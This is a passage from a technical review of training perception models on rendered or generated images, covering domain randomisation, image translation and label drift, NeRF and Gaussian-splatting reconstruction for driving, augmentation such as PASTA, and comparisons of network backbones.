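Random materials helped most with shiny steel balls, probably because a detector can't learn one fixed appearance for an object that reflects its surroundings. Parts scanned with Gaussian splatting and rendered with their own textures scored 91.2 at the 0.5 threshold. *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, the other version of the study, reported 86.6, so scanned textures may be less of a handicap than that lower score suggested.

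When Araya-Martinez and colleagues replaced the random backgrounds with a 3D scan of the real test environment, the score barely changed, going from 93.4 to 93.3. Realistic backgrounds did make a difference in street scenes, but a washer that fills much of the image can be recognised without its surroundings, unlike a distant car.

Industrial parts have other advantages too. The list of objects is short and complete, and the manufacturer usually has an exact CAD model of each one. Mass-produced parts also differ little from one another, apart from scratches or rust. The engineer knows which camera the system will use and roughly how far away the parts will be. The assumption that real scenes fall within the randomised range is therefore close to true here.

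Rendered training data falls short when nobody can specify the target in advance. In *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026) discuss a system that detects scratches on a powder-coated grip and a glossy toy car. The developers had CAD models of both objects but had to invent the scratches with a program. Detectors trained only on renders performed clearly worse than those trained on real images. Sinha and colleagues point out that rendering reproduces only the variations someone has explicitly modelled.

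### People and depth

Training on synthetic images alone now also works well for some tasks with far more varied content. In *DAViD*, Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025) trained models for Microsoft using only images of rendered people. The models take one photograph of a person and estimate the depth of each pixel, the direction each surface faces and a soft outline that includes single strands of hair. They report that the models are as accurate on real images as much larger ones and need a fraction of the compute to train.

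According to Microsoft's *DAViD* page, the dataset has about 300,000 images, split evenly between faces, upper bodies and full bodies. *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Sapiens, one of the models in the comparison, was trained on 300 million images of people, and its successor on one billion. A model trained on a small set of detailed renders can thus compete with one trained on a thousand times as many photographs, at least on these tasks.

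Depth is hard to label by hand, so researchers who want real data reconstruct people from many cameras at once. *From Frames to Sequences* (2026) notes that this is expensive, limits the number of subjects and often loses fine detail.

Another reason is that generators can cover human variation systematically. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) combined 800 body models with 200 recorded motions. That allows 160,000 pairs, of which its 7,500 videos can show at most 5%. Saleh and colleagues add that direct control over diversity helps them correct unfairness in their models, but someone still has to notice which people are missing from the data.

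Depth estimation from a single image has a similar labelling problem. In *Depth Anything V2*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that real depth labels are often wrong for glass and mirrors and too coarse around leaves or chair legs, so they replaced all labelled photographs with 595,000 synthetic images. On a test of transparent surfaces, their model scored 83.6%, compared with 53.5% for its predecessor, which had learned from labelled photographs.

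Networks trained only on the synthetic images made errors that illustrate the content gap. Even the strongest one misjudged the sky and placed people's heads at a different depth from their bodies, because the training scenes included few kinds of sky and no people. Yang and colleagues considered it impractical to build a virtual copy of every kind of scene, so they used this network, trained on the renders' precise labels, to estimate depth in 62 million unlabelled photographs that supplied the missing content. They then trained the final models on those estimates.

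Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, kept this division of labour. They trained the labelling network only on synthetic images, which now covered a wider range of indoor, outdoor and close-up scenes. They then aligned its depth estimates with the rough measurements from real depth sensors. They still trained the final model on real images as well.

*Pixel-Perfect Visual Geometry Estimation* (2026) presents a depth model trained solely on synthetic depth datasets. On five real benchmarks, it outperformed all the other generative depth models compared, including ones built on an image generator trained on photographs. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, reports that older depth models trained on rooms often failed on roads, even when both datasets were real. It attributes the improvement since then to larger models and much larger, more varied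 training sets.

### Open streets

Renders are harder to use for detecting objects on open streets, because they compete with well-labelled real images and because the list of things that may appear on a road has no end. In 2018, a detector trained on images made with structured randomisation scored 52.5 on hard KITTI cars. The same detector scored 45.6 when trained on 70,000 BDD photographs, which were taken in other places, and 88.8 when trained on 6,000 of KITTI's own photographs. Newer detectors may well have narrowed the 36-point gap between renders and KITTI photographs, but that gap was measured on cars, the class with the most 3D models. A generator with 20 pedestrian models is likely to do worse on people, and a test set with only a handful of wheelchair users would hardly reveal failures to detect them.

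## Image translation and scenes reconstructed from footage

Image translation and scene reconstruction can make training images more realistic without a better renderer. Both draw on photographs or footage, which already contain correct light, real materials and the flaws of a real camera. In image translation, a trained network alters a finished render to look like a photograph, and the developer keeps the render's labels. In scene reconstruction, software builds a 3D scene from recorded footage and renders it from new positions. Translation is meant to change only appearance, so it can't add wheelchair users to a virtual town that has none. Reconstruction also brings in real content, but only what the camera recorded.

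### Adversarial translation

A translator can't learn from matched pairs, because no photograph shows the same scene as a render of an invented street. Adversarial training avoids the problem by using two networks. A generator G repaints the render, and a discriminator D scores how much an image looks like a photograph from a chosen collection. Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021), in *Enhancing photorealism enhancement*, built a translator of this kind for the game GTA. In simplified form, the two networks minimise these losses:

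Discriminator: 𝔼[(D(y) − 1)²] + 𝔼[D(G(x, b))²]

Generator: 𝔼[(D(G(x, b)) − 1)²] + 5 × LPIPS(x, G(x, b))

Here x is a render, b is the engine's buffers for it, and y is a photograph. The discriminator lowers its loss by scoring photographs near 1 and repainted renders near 0. The generator lowers the first term of its loss by producing repainted renders that score near 1. LPIPS compares features that a pretrained network extracts from two images, so the second term grows when the repainted image departs from the structure of the render. Without this second term, the generator could output any convincing street scene, whatever the render showed.

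The generator receives depth and the other buffers as input, so it can add gloss to car paint without having to infer where the car is. The discriminator also receives label maps, which a separate pretrained network produces for both the photographs and the original renders, so it can compare road with road and sky with sky.

Richter and colleagues collected 50,000 judgements from crowd workers, who found their results more realistic than those of every other method compared. They also measured image distances, but did not evaluate the results as training data for perception models.

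### Label drift

Image translators typically go wrong by adding, removing or reshaping objects while the labels stay the same. Richter and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in layout. The top of a GTA image usually shows sky, while the top of a Cityscapes photograph often shows trees. A discriminator can therefore identify photographs by the leaves at the top, and the generator lowers its loss by adding trees to the sky. Several earlier translators did this, and some also added a star logo at the bottom of the image, where Cityscapes shows the bonnet of the recording car.

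Suppose a developer runs an image-translation model on 1,000 renders of 1,000 pixels each. Every render has 200 pixels of sky at the top and 100 pixels of trees lower down. In every fourth image, the model replaces the sky with trees, but the labels stay the same. This mislabels 250 × 200 = 50,000 pixels, or 5% of the million pixels in the set. But those pixels make up a third of the 150,000 that now look like trees, and all of the ones that look like trees at the top of the image. A network trained on this set can learn that leaves at the top are sky, and it may then repeat the mistake on tree-lined streets.

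Drift affects object detection in other ways. If the translator removes a pedestrian, the labelled box surrounds empty road, and training rewards a false alarm. If it adds a pedestrian, that pedestrian has no box, and training penalises the detector for a correct detection. If it narrows a car from 100 pixels to 80, a perfect box around the narrowed car has an IoU of only 0.8 with the label.

Richter and colleagues reduced the problem by showing the discriminator patches covering about 7% of the image, instead of the usual 30 to 50%, and by pairing patches with similar content. Their results were still less convincing for objects that are rare in the photographs, such as pedestrians close to the camera, who are among those a driving system most needs to recognise.

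### Real-world accuracy after translation

Pasios and Nikolaidis adapted this translator to CARLA. They trained a pixel-labelling network on renders from two virtual towns, before and after translating them to resemble Cityscapes images, and measured its mIoU on 500 Cityscapes photographs. They also tried VSAIT, a translator that doesn't use the engine's buffers.

| Training images | Town10HD | Town01 |
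|---|---|---|
| Original renders | 16.5 | 14.7 |
| Translated by VSAIT | 26.9 | 27.5 |
| Translated by CARLA2Real | 30.2 | 31.9 |
| Cityscapes photographs | 51.5 | 51.5 |

The scenes and labels are the same before and after translation, so the gain comes from appearance. CARLA2Real closed 39% of the gap to real training images for Town10HD and 47% for Town01. Town01 has much cruder object models, yet its translated images performed slightly better than Town10HD's. Translation probably helps most when the original renders are poor, which may be why Araya-Martinez and colleagues saw only limited gains from retouching images of industrial parts.

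The translator learned its style from photographs in Cityscapes, the dataset also used for the test, so part of translation's gain may come from imitating that dataset's camera and weather. A car with a different camera in another country might benefit less.

The improvement also varied widely between classes. For Town10HD, the IoU for road rose from 27.8 to 84.9, close to the 91.6 of the network trained on photographs. Road, buildings and pavement together account for about two thirds of the total gain. The IoU for people rose from 0.6 to 6.4 and for traffic signs from 2.0 to 2.4, whereas the network trained on photographs reached 28.2 for people and 25.0 for signs. Pasios and Nikolaidis attribute the low scores to the content gap. CARLA has a single bus model, and its traffic signs are American while those in Cityscapes are German.

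Translators that allow more drift have achieved much less. In earlier work that Pasios and Nikolaidis review, translating GTA or SYNTHIA images barely improved pixel labelling on real photographs, and visual errors cancelled out much of the benefit. *REGEN* (2025) reports that older translators produced many artefacts on game images, and that information from the game engine makes newer ones more robust.

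### Diffusion models as translators

Diffusion models, which are behind most current image generators, learn to remove noise. In one common version, training mixes an image z₀ with random noise ε,

zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε,

and the network learns to predict the difference ε − z₀. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise at t = 1 and uses these predictions to move towards t = 0 in small steps.

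One way to edit a render is to add noise and have a generative model remove it. Most of the render survives at a noise level of t = 0.2, but little does at t = 0.8, where the model fills in whatever usually appears in its training images. More noise therefore allows larger improvements to materials and shapes but causes more label drift. Other editors take the render as an additional input and follow a text instruction.

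*A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (Pasios, 2026) combined the two kinds of translator. FLUX.2-4B Klein, a general-purpose diffusion editor, first repainted each image with an instruction to keep every object in place. REGEN, an adversarial translator that needs only the finished image, then shifted the result towards the look of KITTI or Cityscapes. The test images were 2,126 frames from Virtual KITTI 2 and 456 aerial frames from GTA. The table gives CMMD, a distance between two collections of images, so lower values mean a closer match.

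| Images | Virtual KITTI 2 to KITTI | Virtual KITTI 2 to Cityscapes | GTA to KITTI | GTA to Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.73 | 4.81 | 6.32 | 6.33 |
| FLUX | 2.49 | 4.56 | 5.67 | 5.33 |
| REGEN | 2.73 | 3.92 | 4.73 | 4.86 |
| FLUX, then REGEN | 1.78 | 3.75 | 3.96 | 4.33 |

REGEN alone came closer to the photographs than FLUX alone in three of the four comparisons. Pasios concludes that matching a particular set of photographs matters more than FLUX's stronger changes to shapes and materials. The FLUX prompt may also have affected the result, because it specified the look of a high-end cinema camera with film grain and, where appropriate, a shallow depth of field, which cameras on cars don't produce.

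Pasios checked for label drift by running pretrained networks on the images and comparing their output with the original labels. On Virtual KITTI 2, mIoU rose from 52.2 to 53.4 for the KITTI style and to 55.9 for the Cityscapes style. On GTA, mAP rose from 48.2 to 49.1 for the KITTI style and fell to 47.7 for the Cityscapes style.

These averages don't rule out drift, because a more realistic appearance also raises agreement. Suppose a detector finds 50 of 100 rendered pedestrians. If the translator erases 10 of them and makes the other 90 more lifelike, the detector might find 60% of those, or 54. Agreement with the labels rises, even though 10 labels now describe pedestrians who are no longer in the image. Pasios also checked agreement only for the combination, not for FLUX alone, and didn't train any perception model on the images, so the results don't show whether the combination improves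 real-world accuracy.

Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *NeuralSRender*. Their translator is a video diffusion model that works from the engine's geometry and material buffers, with a text prompt to set the weather and time of day. Training it is difficult because simulators supply exact buffers but unrealistic images, while for real videos another network has to estimate the buffers. They first trained the model to follow exact buffers from synthetic videos, then froze that part and trained a small add-on with real videos, so that errors in the estimated buffers would do less damage.

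Replacing raw renders with translated videos raised average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 35.1 to 40.6 on nuImages, a set of real driving photographs, and mIoU from 32.4 to 40.8 on Cityscapes. The real videos came from another collection, OpenDV, so these gains depend less on imitating the test photographs than CARLA2Real's do.

The choice of buffers also affects image quality. When Lu and colleagues guided the model with only depth or edges, it produced overly smooth images with wrong textures, colours and even object types. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists artefacts, hallucinations and extra running time as remaining problems of generative methods for driving simulation.

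### Rebuilding a scene from footage

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the software samples points along the line of sight and adds up their colours:

C = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, where Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour at sample i, αᵢ is the share of light that the sample blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that passes through everything in front of it. If the first sample blocks 60% of the light, the second can contribute at most 40% of the pixel's colour. Training adjusts the network until the rendered pixels match the recorded ones.

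Gaussian splatting uses the same sum but replaces the network with soft-edged blobs, which are also used to scan single objects. This makes rendering much faster. In a driving scene, some of the blobs follow a path over time, so the developer can move a car as well as the camera.

Reconstructing a street from footage captures its real dirt, clutter and worn paint, and nobody has to model it by hand. But unlike a hand-built scene, the reconstruction doesn't come with exact labels, so people must label the footage or another network must estimate the labels. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) notes that radiance fields have trouble when the weather, the light or passing objects change between recordings.

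Quality also drops when the scene is rendered from positions off the recorded path. A moving car records the road ahead from nearly a single line, so a patch of the scene can sit at the wrong distance and still look right in every recorded frame. Suppose a patch is 20 metres away, the reconstruction places it at 25 metres, and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. When the camera moves sideways, the patch shifts in the image by the focal length times the camera's movement, divided by the patch's distance. If the camera moves 10 centimetres, the patch shifts by 4 pixels instead of 5, which hardly matters. If it moves 2 metres, the patch shifts by 80 pixels instead of 100. An error of 20 pixels can visibly tear an object apart if its neighbouring patches have different errors. As with scanned objects, surfaces that the camera never recorded are missing or guessed.

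### Detectors on real and reconstructed frames

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) tested whether perception models behave alike on real and reconstructed images. The researchers took models trained on photographs from the nuScenes driving dataset and ran them on frames rendered by NeuRAD, a radiance field for driving scenes. This reverses the usual sim-to-real test. It shows whether a reconstruction can replace real footage when developers test a system, but not whether it makes good training data.

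Three of the models detect objects in 3D, and MapTRv2 draws a map of lane dividers, road edges and crossings. The scores are mAP. The two right-hand columns show results after further training on photographs that a translation network had altered to show the typical flaws of NeRF images.

| Model | Real frames | Reconstructed frames | Real, after further training | Reconstructed, after further training |
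|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 32.5 | 24.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 31.4 | 26.1 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 37.5 | 33.0 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 62.5 | 56.8 |

The same images lowered FCOS3D's score by 58% and BEVFormer's by 24%, so a reconstruction may be good enough for testing one detector but not another. Further training improved every model's performance on reconstructed frames, but it lowered PETR's score on real frames by 7 points.

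These conditions were favourable because the frames lay on the recorded path and Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain. When they moved the virtual camera one metre sideways, BEVFormer's agreement with its own detections on the real frames fell from 77% to 68%. At two metres, which is less than a lane change, it fell to 60%, and MapTRv2's score fell from 59.2 to 39.6.

Some of that loss may come from the unusual views rather than poor rendering, but there are no real photographs from the shifted positions to check this against. A test with rotated cameras supports this explanation. On a version of the dataset that keeps training and test locations apart, MapTRv2 scored 5.2 on views turned by 90°. After further training that included rotated reconstructions, it scored 17.3, and its score on real photographs rose from 26.6 to 27.5. The small improvement on real photographs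 suggests that reconstructed frames can add useful viewpoints to a training set.

Later tests report closer agreement, though many compare planned paths rather than detections. *RealEngine* (2025) found that planners trained on real data scored about 1% differently on its reconstructions than on real images. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, tested another planner and found an average path error of 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 on images from its own simulator and 1.15 on images from RealEngine. The two papers use different planners and measures, but their results still give developers reason not to rely only on a simulator's own consistency test.

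A planned path is also a lenient test of perception, since it may not change if the detector misses a parked car that isn't in the way. *SaLF* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it compared detections as well as predictions and plans on 187 highway sequences. Its reconstructions came closer to real data on all three than those of an earlier system, UniSim, but highways are fairly simple scenes. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compared a real urban drive with two simulated versions of it, one rendered with Gaussian splatting and the other with CARLA's standard renderer. The driving model behaved more as it had on the real street in the Gaussian splatting version, but this was a single scenario.

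### Faster reconstruction and video world models

Reconstruction used to take minutes or hours of computing time for each clip. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) presents a network that reconstructs a 10 to 20 second drive in about 1.5 seconds, with separate layers for the static scene, moving objects and the sky. On the Waymo dataset, its images scored 2.01 decibels better than the strongest rival tested, equivalent to about 37% less mean squared pixel error. Slower methods that optimise each scene separately still give somewhat better quality.

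Unlike Instant NuRec, video world models can generate areas and events that no camera recorded. They produce driving footage from earlier frames and from instructions such as a planned path, a street layout or text. NVIDIA points out that their output is 2D video, not a 3D scene in which a planner can move freely. Some developers combine the approaches by using a video generator to repair ghosting and gaps when they render a reconstruction from a new position.

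Generated video makes label drift harder to avoid in training data for perception. *SimScale* (2025) describes generators that take 3D boxes or maps as input, and these inputs could then serve as labels. But the boxes only guide the generator, which may follow them loosely or add objects that have no box.

World models also have content gaps, because real driving data contains little bad driving. According to a September 2026 talk by the computer scientist Andreas Geiger, listed in KE:SAI's *Talks*, adding simulated examples of unusual manoeuvres makes these models better at following commands that no expert driver would give. Geiger also describes World Engine, which uses Gaussian splatting to reconstruct dangerous situations. Further training of a driving policy in these scenes reduced collisions by 45%, the same effect as using 14 times more data in the original training. The policy probably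 benefited mainly from practising rare events, so this result is better evidence for the value of scene content than for the value of realistic pixels.

### Generated images compared with real ones

A generator learns realism from photographs, so a developer could instead train a perception model directly on those photographs. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two options for image classification. The researchers generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and retrieved matching photographs from LAION-2B, the dataset used to train it. They used each set to adapt CLIP, a pretrained vision model, to five classification tasks.

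Retrieved photographs did as well as generated images, or better, on every task. Accuracy in recognising aircraft types rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% with the same number of photographs. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 photographs. Adding generated images to the full set of photographs lowered accuracy.

Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it, to separate the effect of the generator's artefacts from that of differences in content. The resulting images kept the photographs' content but took on the generator's blur and other flaws. Even the weakest treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, so artefacts do harm. Accuracy on ImageNet's broad categories hardly changed until the treatment was fairly strong.

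Photographs treated at half strength had heavy artefacts but still showed the right number of engines and wheels. Training on them worked much better than training on images generated from text. Wrong content therefore also explains part of the shortfall. Generated pictures of an Airbus A320, for example, often had the wrong engines or landing gear.

Geng and colleagues tested only versions 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, because no other modern generator had public training data from which to retrieve photographs. The shortfall may be a different size with current models, which probably leave fewer artefacts, although faulty textures and objects still appeared in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The underlying argument, that a generator's only information about aircraft comes from its training images, doesn't depend on image quality.

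That argument applies less to translated renders, because the simulator adds scenes and labels that the generator never had. This may be why Lu and colleagues gained accuracy, while Geng and colleagues found that photographs worked better. But the two studies also used different baselines. Lu and colleagues compared their videos with other synthetic data, so we don't know whether labelling some of the real videos used to train their translator would have improved accuracy more.

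## How the network and its training change the gap

Changing the network that learns from the renders can affect the gap as much as changing the images through image translation or reconstruction. In one experiment on aircraft refuelling, one detector lost 18 points when tested on real footage, while another trained on the same renders lost less than 1 point.

### Shortcut learning

Training adjusts a network to predict the labels of its training images from any evidence that works. *Shortcut learning* occurs when the network relies on a regularity that predicts the label in the training images but not in real use. Renders contain many such regularities, which people may not notice. Rüter gives incorrect shadows and unnaturally sharp edges as examples. Repeated content can have the same effect. For example, a network trained in CARLA can recognise buses by the exact proportions and paint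 of the simulator's only bus model.

Suppose shape identifies pedestrians correctly in only 95% of renders, because some pedestrians are far away or partly hidden, while edge sharpness identifies them in 99%. Relying on edge sharpness gives the lower loss, so training favours it, even if shape would work 90% of the time on real footage and edge sharpness only 50%.

Better rendering removes a shortcut only if it corrects the rendering flaw that the network relies on. Training can also remove the shortcut by making the flaw an unreliable cue, so that using it no longer lowers the loss. Domain randomisation does this by varying the virtual scene, and augmentation does it by altering the rendered image.

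### Missing variation in fine detail

Renders and photographs differ partly in their spatial frequencies. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as a bright sky above a dark road, while high frequencies are fine texture, sharp edges and noise. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). The phases carry most of the information about what the image shows.

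In *PASTA*, Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022) compared images from the game GTA with three collections of street photographs. For each image, they calculated the standard deviation of the log amplitudes within a band of frequencies, then averaged the results over each dataset. The high-frequency amplitudes varied considerably less in the game images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues think rendering probably causes this, since a road in a game, for example, has less varied texture than a real one.

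Their augmentation method, also called PASTA, adds the missing variation at random. It splits each training image into amplitudes and phases, multiplies every amplitude by a random factor, and reassembles the image with the original phases. The factor for the frequency [m, n] comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation

σ[m, n] = (2α √((m² + n²) / (H² + W²)))ᵏ + β

where H and W are the image's height and width in pixels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set α to 3, k to 2 and β to 0.25. At the lowest frequency, the bracket is 0 and σ is 0.25, so the broad pattern of light and dark changes moderately. Halfway to the highest frequency, σ is 1.5² + 0.25 = 2.5, and at the highest it is 3² + 0.25 = 9.25. The image stays recognisable despite such large factors because high-frequency amplitudes are small to begin with.

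A pixel-labelling network trained on GTA images without PASTA had an mIoU of 73.5 on GTA and 29.0 on Cityscapes. Training with PASTA raised its Cityscapes score to 44.1, recovering about a third of the drop. The gain is similar to what CARLA2Real achieved by translating CARLA's renders, although the networks and renders differ. CARLA2Real also needed Cityscapes photographs to learn from, while PASTA needs no photographs.

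The result fits the idea that networks rely too much on the uniform fine detail of renders, but doesn't prove it. PASTA also disturbs the low frequencies, and almost any disturbance might help, as with the camera effects that Carlson and colleagues tested. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, PASTA helps object detection most when combined with RandAugment, which applies a few randomly chosen standard augmentations to each image.

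Other methods create variation inside the network by changing the mean and standard deviation of the features it computes from an image, since these statistics largely reflect the image's style. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a version that multiplies these statistics by random factors. It significantly improved detection in unfamiliar conditions when the researchers applied it to the first few layers. Such methods take less computation than repainting images, and they can't introduce artefacts into the images because they don't change the pixels.

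### Colour and blur

Rüter's thesis contains the broadest comparison of networks and augmentations, with over 1,700 trained variants. It covers three tasks, each with its own renders and real test images:

- **Refuelling.** The network has to find the drogue, a basket at the end of the fuel hose that trails behind a tanker aircraft. The renders show it in every possible position in the image, including partly outside the frame.
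- **Ruralscapes.** The network labels pixels in drone footage of villages in a mountainous part of Europe. Rüter's group built a virtual valley in a similar style, without copying individual houses.
- **KITTI.** The network labels pixels in street photographs after training on Virtual KITTI 2.

Rüter tested 25 augmentations, applying each to half of the training images. The tests used three detectors on the refuelling task and five pixel-labelling networks on each of the other tasks. The table shows the median change in the score on real images as a percentage of the score without augmentation, so a gain of 5% on a score of 40 is 2 points.

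| Augmentation | Refuelling | KITTI | Ruralscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | +1.8% | +6.0% | +4.8% |
| RGB shift | +0.9% | +3.5% | +5.7% |
| Motion blur | +5.8% | +2.7% | −1.6% |
| Gaussian noise | +2.3% | +0.7% | −0.5% |
| Glass blur | −0.4% | −13.8% | −7.9% |
| All 25 together | −3.7% | −17.1% | −15.2% |

Only colour jitter and RGB shift improved the median on all three datasets. Colour jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and RGB shift adds a random amount to each colour channel. Both improved transfer even though they can produce colours that no camera would record, and so often make the renders look less like photographs. Rüter suggests that they work as domain randomisation of colour, which stops the network from relying on the exact colours of the virtual world.

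The other augmentations seem to help when they imitate something in the real footage. Motion blur was best for refuelling, where the drogue moves constantly and the original renders had no blur. Glass blur imitates a view through textured glass, which none of the test images show. Using all 25 together altered some images so much that people in the street were hardly visible.

These gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. Rüter trained each network three times for this experiment and kept the best run. For two of the networks, that run scored 3.3 and 3.7 points higher than an earlier run with the same settings, while the median gain from RGB shift on Ruralscapes is about 2 points. The effect of RGB shift also varied widely between networks, lowering one network's score on Ruralscapes by 10% and raising another's by 14%. The consistency of the gains across datasets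 is better evidence for colour augmentation than any single figure.

### Different networks trained on the same renders

Rüter trained 12 detectors and 27 pixel-labelling networks on the same renders, each with several learning rates and optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights). For each backbone, Rüter reports the variant that did best on the real test images. The table lists the backbones with the smallest and largest drop from renders to real images, and the one with the highest real score. All the detectors in the table are Faster R-CNN and all the pixel-labelling networks are UPerNet, so only the backbone and the training settings vary.

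| Dataset | Backbone | Renders | Real images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling, smallest drop | MobileNetV3-Large | 77.9 | 77.2 | 0.7 |
| Refuelling, largest drop | VGG-16 | 88.5 | 70.5 | 18.0 |
| Refuelling, best on real images | ResNet-50 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 9.8 |
| KITTI, smallest drop | ResNet-101 | 58.1 | 54.5 | 3.6 |
| KITTI, largest drop | ConvNeXt-T | 65.1 | 46.3 | 18.7 |
| KITTI, best on real images | Swin-B | 66.8 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
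| Ruralscapes, smallest drop | Twins-SVT-S | 56.7 | 37.5 | 19.2 |
| Ruralscapes, largest drop | Twins-SVT-B | 82.0 | 35.1 | 47.0 |
| Ruralscapes, best on real images | ResNet-50 | 77.2 | 46.2 | 31.0 |

The drop differed between backbones by up to 17.3 points for refuelling, 15.1 for KITTI and 27.8 for Ruralscapes. When Rüter varied only the part of the network after the backbone, the drop changed less, by at most 3.5, 8.6 and 13.4 points respectively.

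The largest of these differences, 27.8 points between Twins-SVT-S and Twins-SVT-B, is a poor guide to real performance. The two are different sizes of the same backbone, and almost all of the difference comes from their scores on renders. Their scores on the real Ruralscapes images differ by only 2.4 points. The larger version may have fitted too closely to the virtual valley, which also supplied the synthetic test images. The two were also trained with different optimisers, and Rüter found that stochastic gradient descent, the simpler kind, tended to produce smaller drops than Adam and its relatives. Not all of the difference is therefore due to the backbone.

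The backbone with the smallest drop did not have the best score on real images in any of the three datasets. Scores on renders did not reliably predict scores on real images either. Across all the pixel-labelling networks on Ruralscapes, Rüter's regression line associates an extra 10 points on renders with only 2.3 more on real images. For refuelling, the figure was 8.4. Choosing a network by its score on held-out renders would therefore work fairly well for refuelling but could easily lead to a bad choice for Ruralscapes.

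Rüter avoided this problem by using real images to decide when to stop training and which variant to report. After the initial pretraining, the network was trained only on renders, but a developer with no real images couldn't make those choices the same way and would probably end up with a worse network.

Larger networks didn't always transfer better. In the refuelling task, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 scored within a point of one another on real images. Small networks may have an advantage in such simple scenes because they have less capacity to memorise the quirks of rendered images. But on the two pixel-labelling tasks, the largest Swin backbone did best and the smallest did worst.

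### Do transformers transfer better?

Convolutional networks such as ResNet build features from small filters that combine neighbouring pixels. Vision transformers such as Swin and Twins divide the image into patches and calculate how much each patch should draw on others. Research that Rüter reviews found that transformers rely more on shape and less on texture than convolutional networks do. Saleh and colleagues found that the shapes of game objects tend to be more realistic than their surfaces, so transformers should have an advantage when they learn from renders.

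Rüter found no consistent advantage for transformers over convolutional networks. On the real KITTI images, the best transformer scored 58.0 and the best convolutional network 56.3, a difference smaller than the variation between some training runs. On Ruralscapes, the convolutional ResNet-50 beat the best transformer by 7 points. The transformers' KITTI scores ranged from 28.2 to 58.0, so "transformer" is too broad a category to guide the choice of a network.

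Other studies report the opposite. In one that Rüter cites, transformers outperformed convolutional networks on real images after training on the same synthetic data. Hofmeijer and colleagues list several more in which transformers were more robust to general changes between training and test conditions.

The amount of training data could explain the disagreement. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and usually need more examples, but Rüter's pixel-labelling networks were trained on fewer than 2,000 renders. Hofmeijer and colleagues similarly report that ViTDet, a transformer-based detector, performs well in unfamiliar conditions after pretraining on massive datasets but much worse after training on smaller ones. Another transformer detector, DETR, did comparatively poorly in unfamiliar conditions, possibly because of how it matches predictions to labelled boxes.

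Rüter doubts that a shortage of data is the whole explanation, because augmentation makes a dataset more varied but helped transformers no more than it helped convolutional networks. This is a weak test, since recolouring an image of a street does not add a new street to the dataset. But the colour augmentations did improve the transformers, which suggests that wrong colours can still harm a network that relies more on shape.

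### Renders against scarce photographs

In the last part of the thesis, Rüter compared the best networks trained on renders with the same networks trained on real images.

| Training images | Refuelling (mAP) | Ruralscapes (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 64.3 | 67.0 |
| Renders | 78.1 | 49.5 |
| Renders with the best augmentation | 82.6 | 51.6 |

For refuelling, training on renders scored 13.8 points higher than training on real images, or 18.3 points higher with motion blur. The render training set had 8,000 images, while the real one had only 414, all from a different refuelling approach than the test images. Rüter attributes the result mainly to coverage. The real images contained few drogues at the edge of the frame, and the detector trained on them often missed drogues there. The scene is also simple, with a few grey objects against the sky. A characteristic mistake of the detectors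 trained on renders was labelling the receiving aircraft's fuel probe as a drogue. The probe's 3D model looked noticeably different from the real probe.

The comparison somewhat favours the renders. Rüter chose the network, its training settings and the motion blur because they gave good results on the real test images after training on renders, and reused the network and settings for the real training images. The lead of 13.8 points is therefore a safer estimate than 18.3, though it's probably still a little too high. The result shows only that many well-planned renders can beat a few hundred photographs, which is the situation aviation developers often face.

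For Ruralscapes, renders fell 17.5 points short of real images, or 15.4 with the best augmentation. The shortfall after augmentation was largest for roads, at 26 points. Rüter offers three explanations:

- The drone often flew along the same main road, so some real training images closely resemble the test images, even though they come from different videos.
- People outlined many buildings coarsely, so the networks trained on renders lose points for their exact outlines.
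- Some labels are debatable. The annotators labelled a construction site as greenery, for example.

Rüter concludes that these factors explain much of the difference. They are real problems, and the first fits the especially large shortfall on roads. But Rüter identified them by looking at example images and did not measure how many points each one accounts for. A test on a different village with exact labels would show how much of the 15.4 points remains. The networks trained on renders also missed more cars, which coarse building outlines can't explain.

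### Adding a few real images

Most developers have at least some photographs, and they can use them in three ways. *Mixing* combines photographs and renders in one training set. *Fine-tuning* trains on renders first and then on photographs alone. *Pretraining* trains on photographs first, usually from a large public collection made for another purpose, and then on renders. Pretraining is so common that a network described as "trained only on synthetic images" has usually learned something from photographs. All of Rüter's networks, for example, started from weights learned on photographs.

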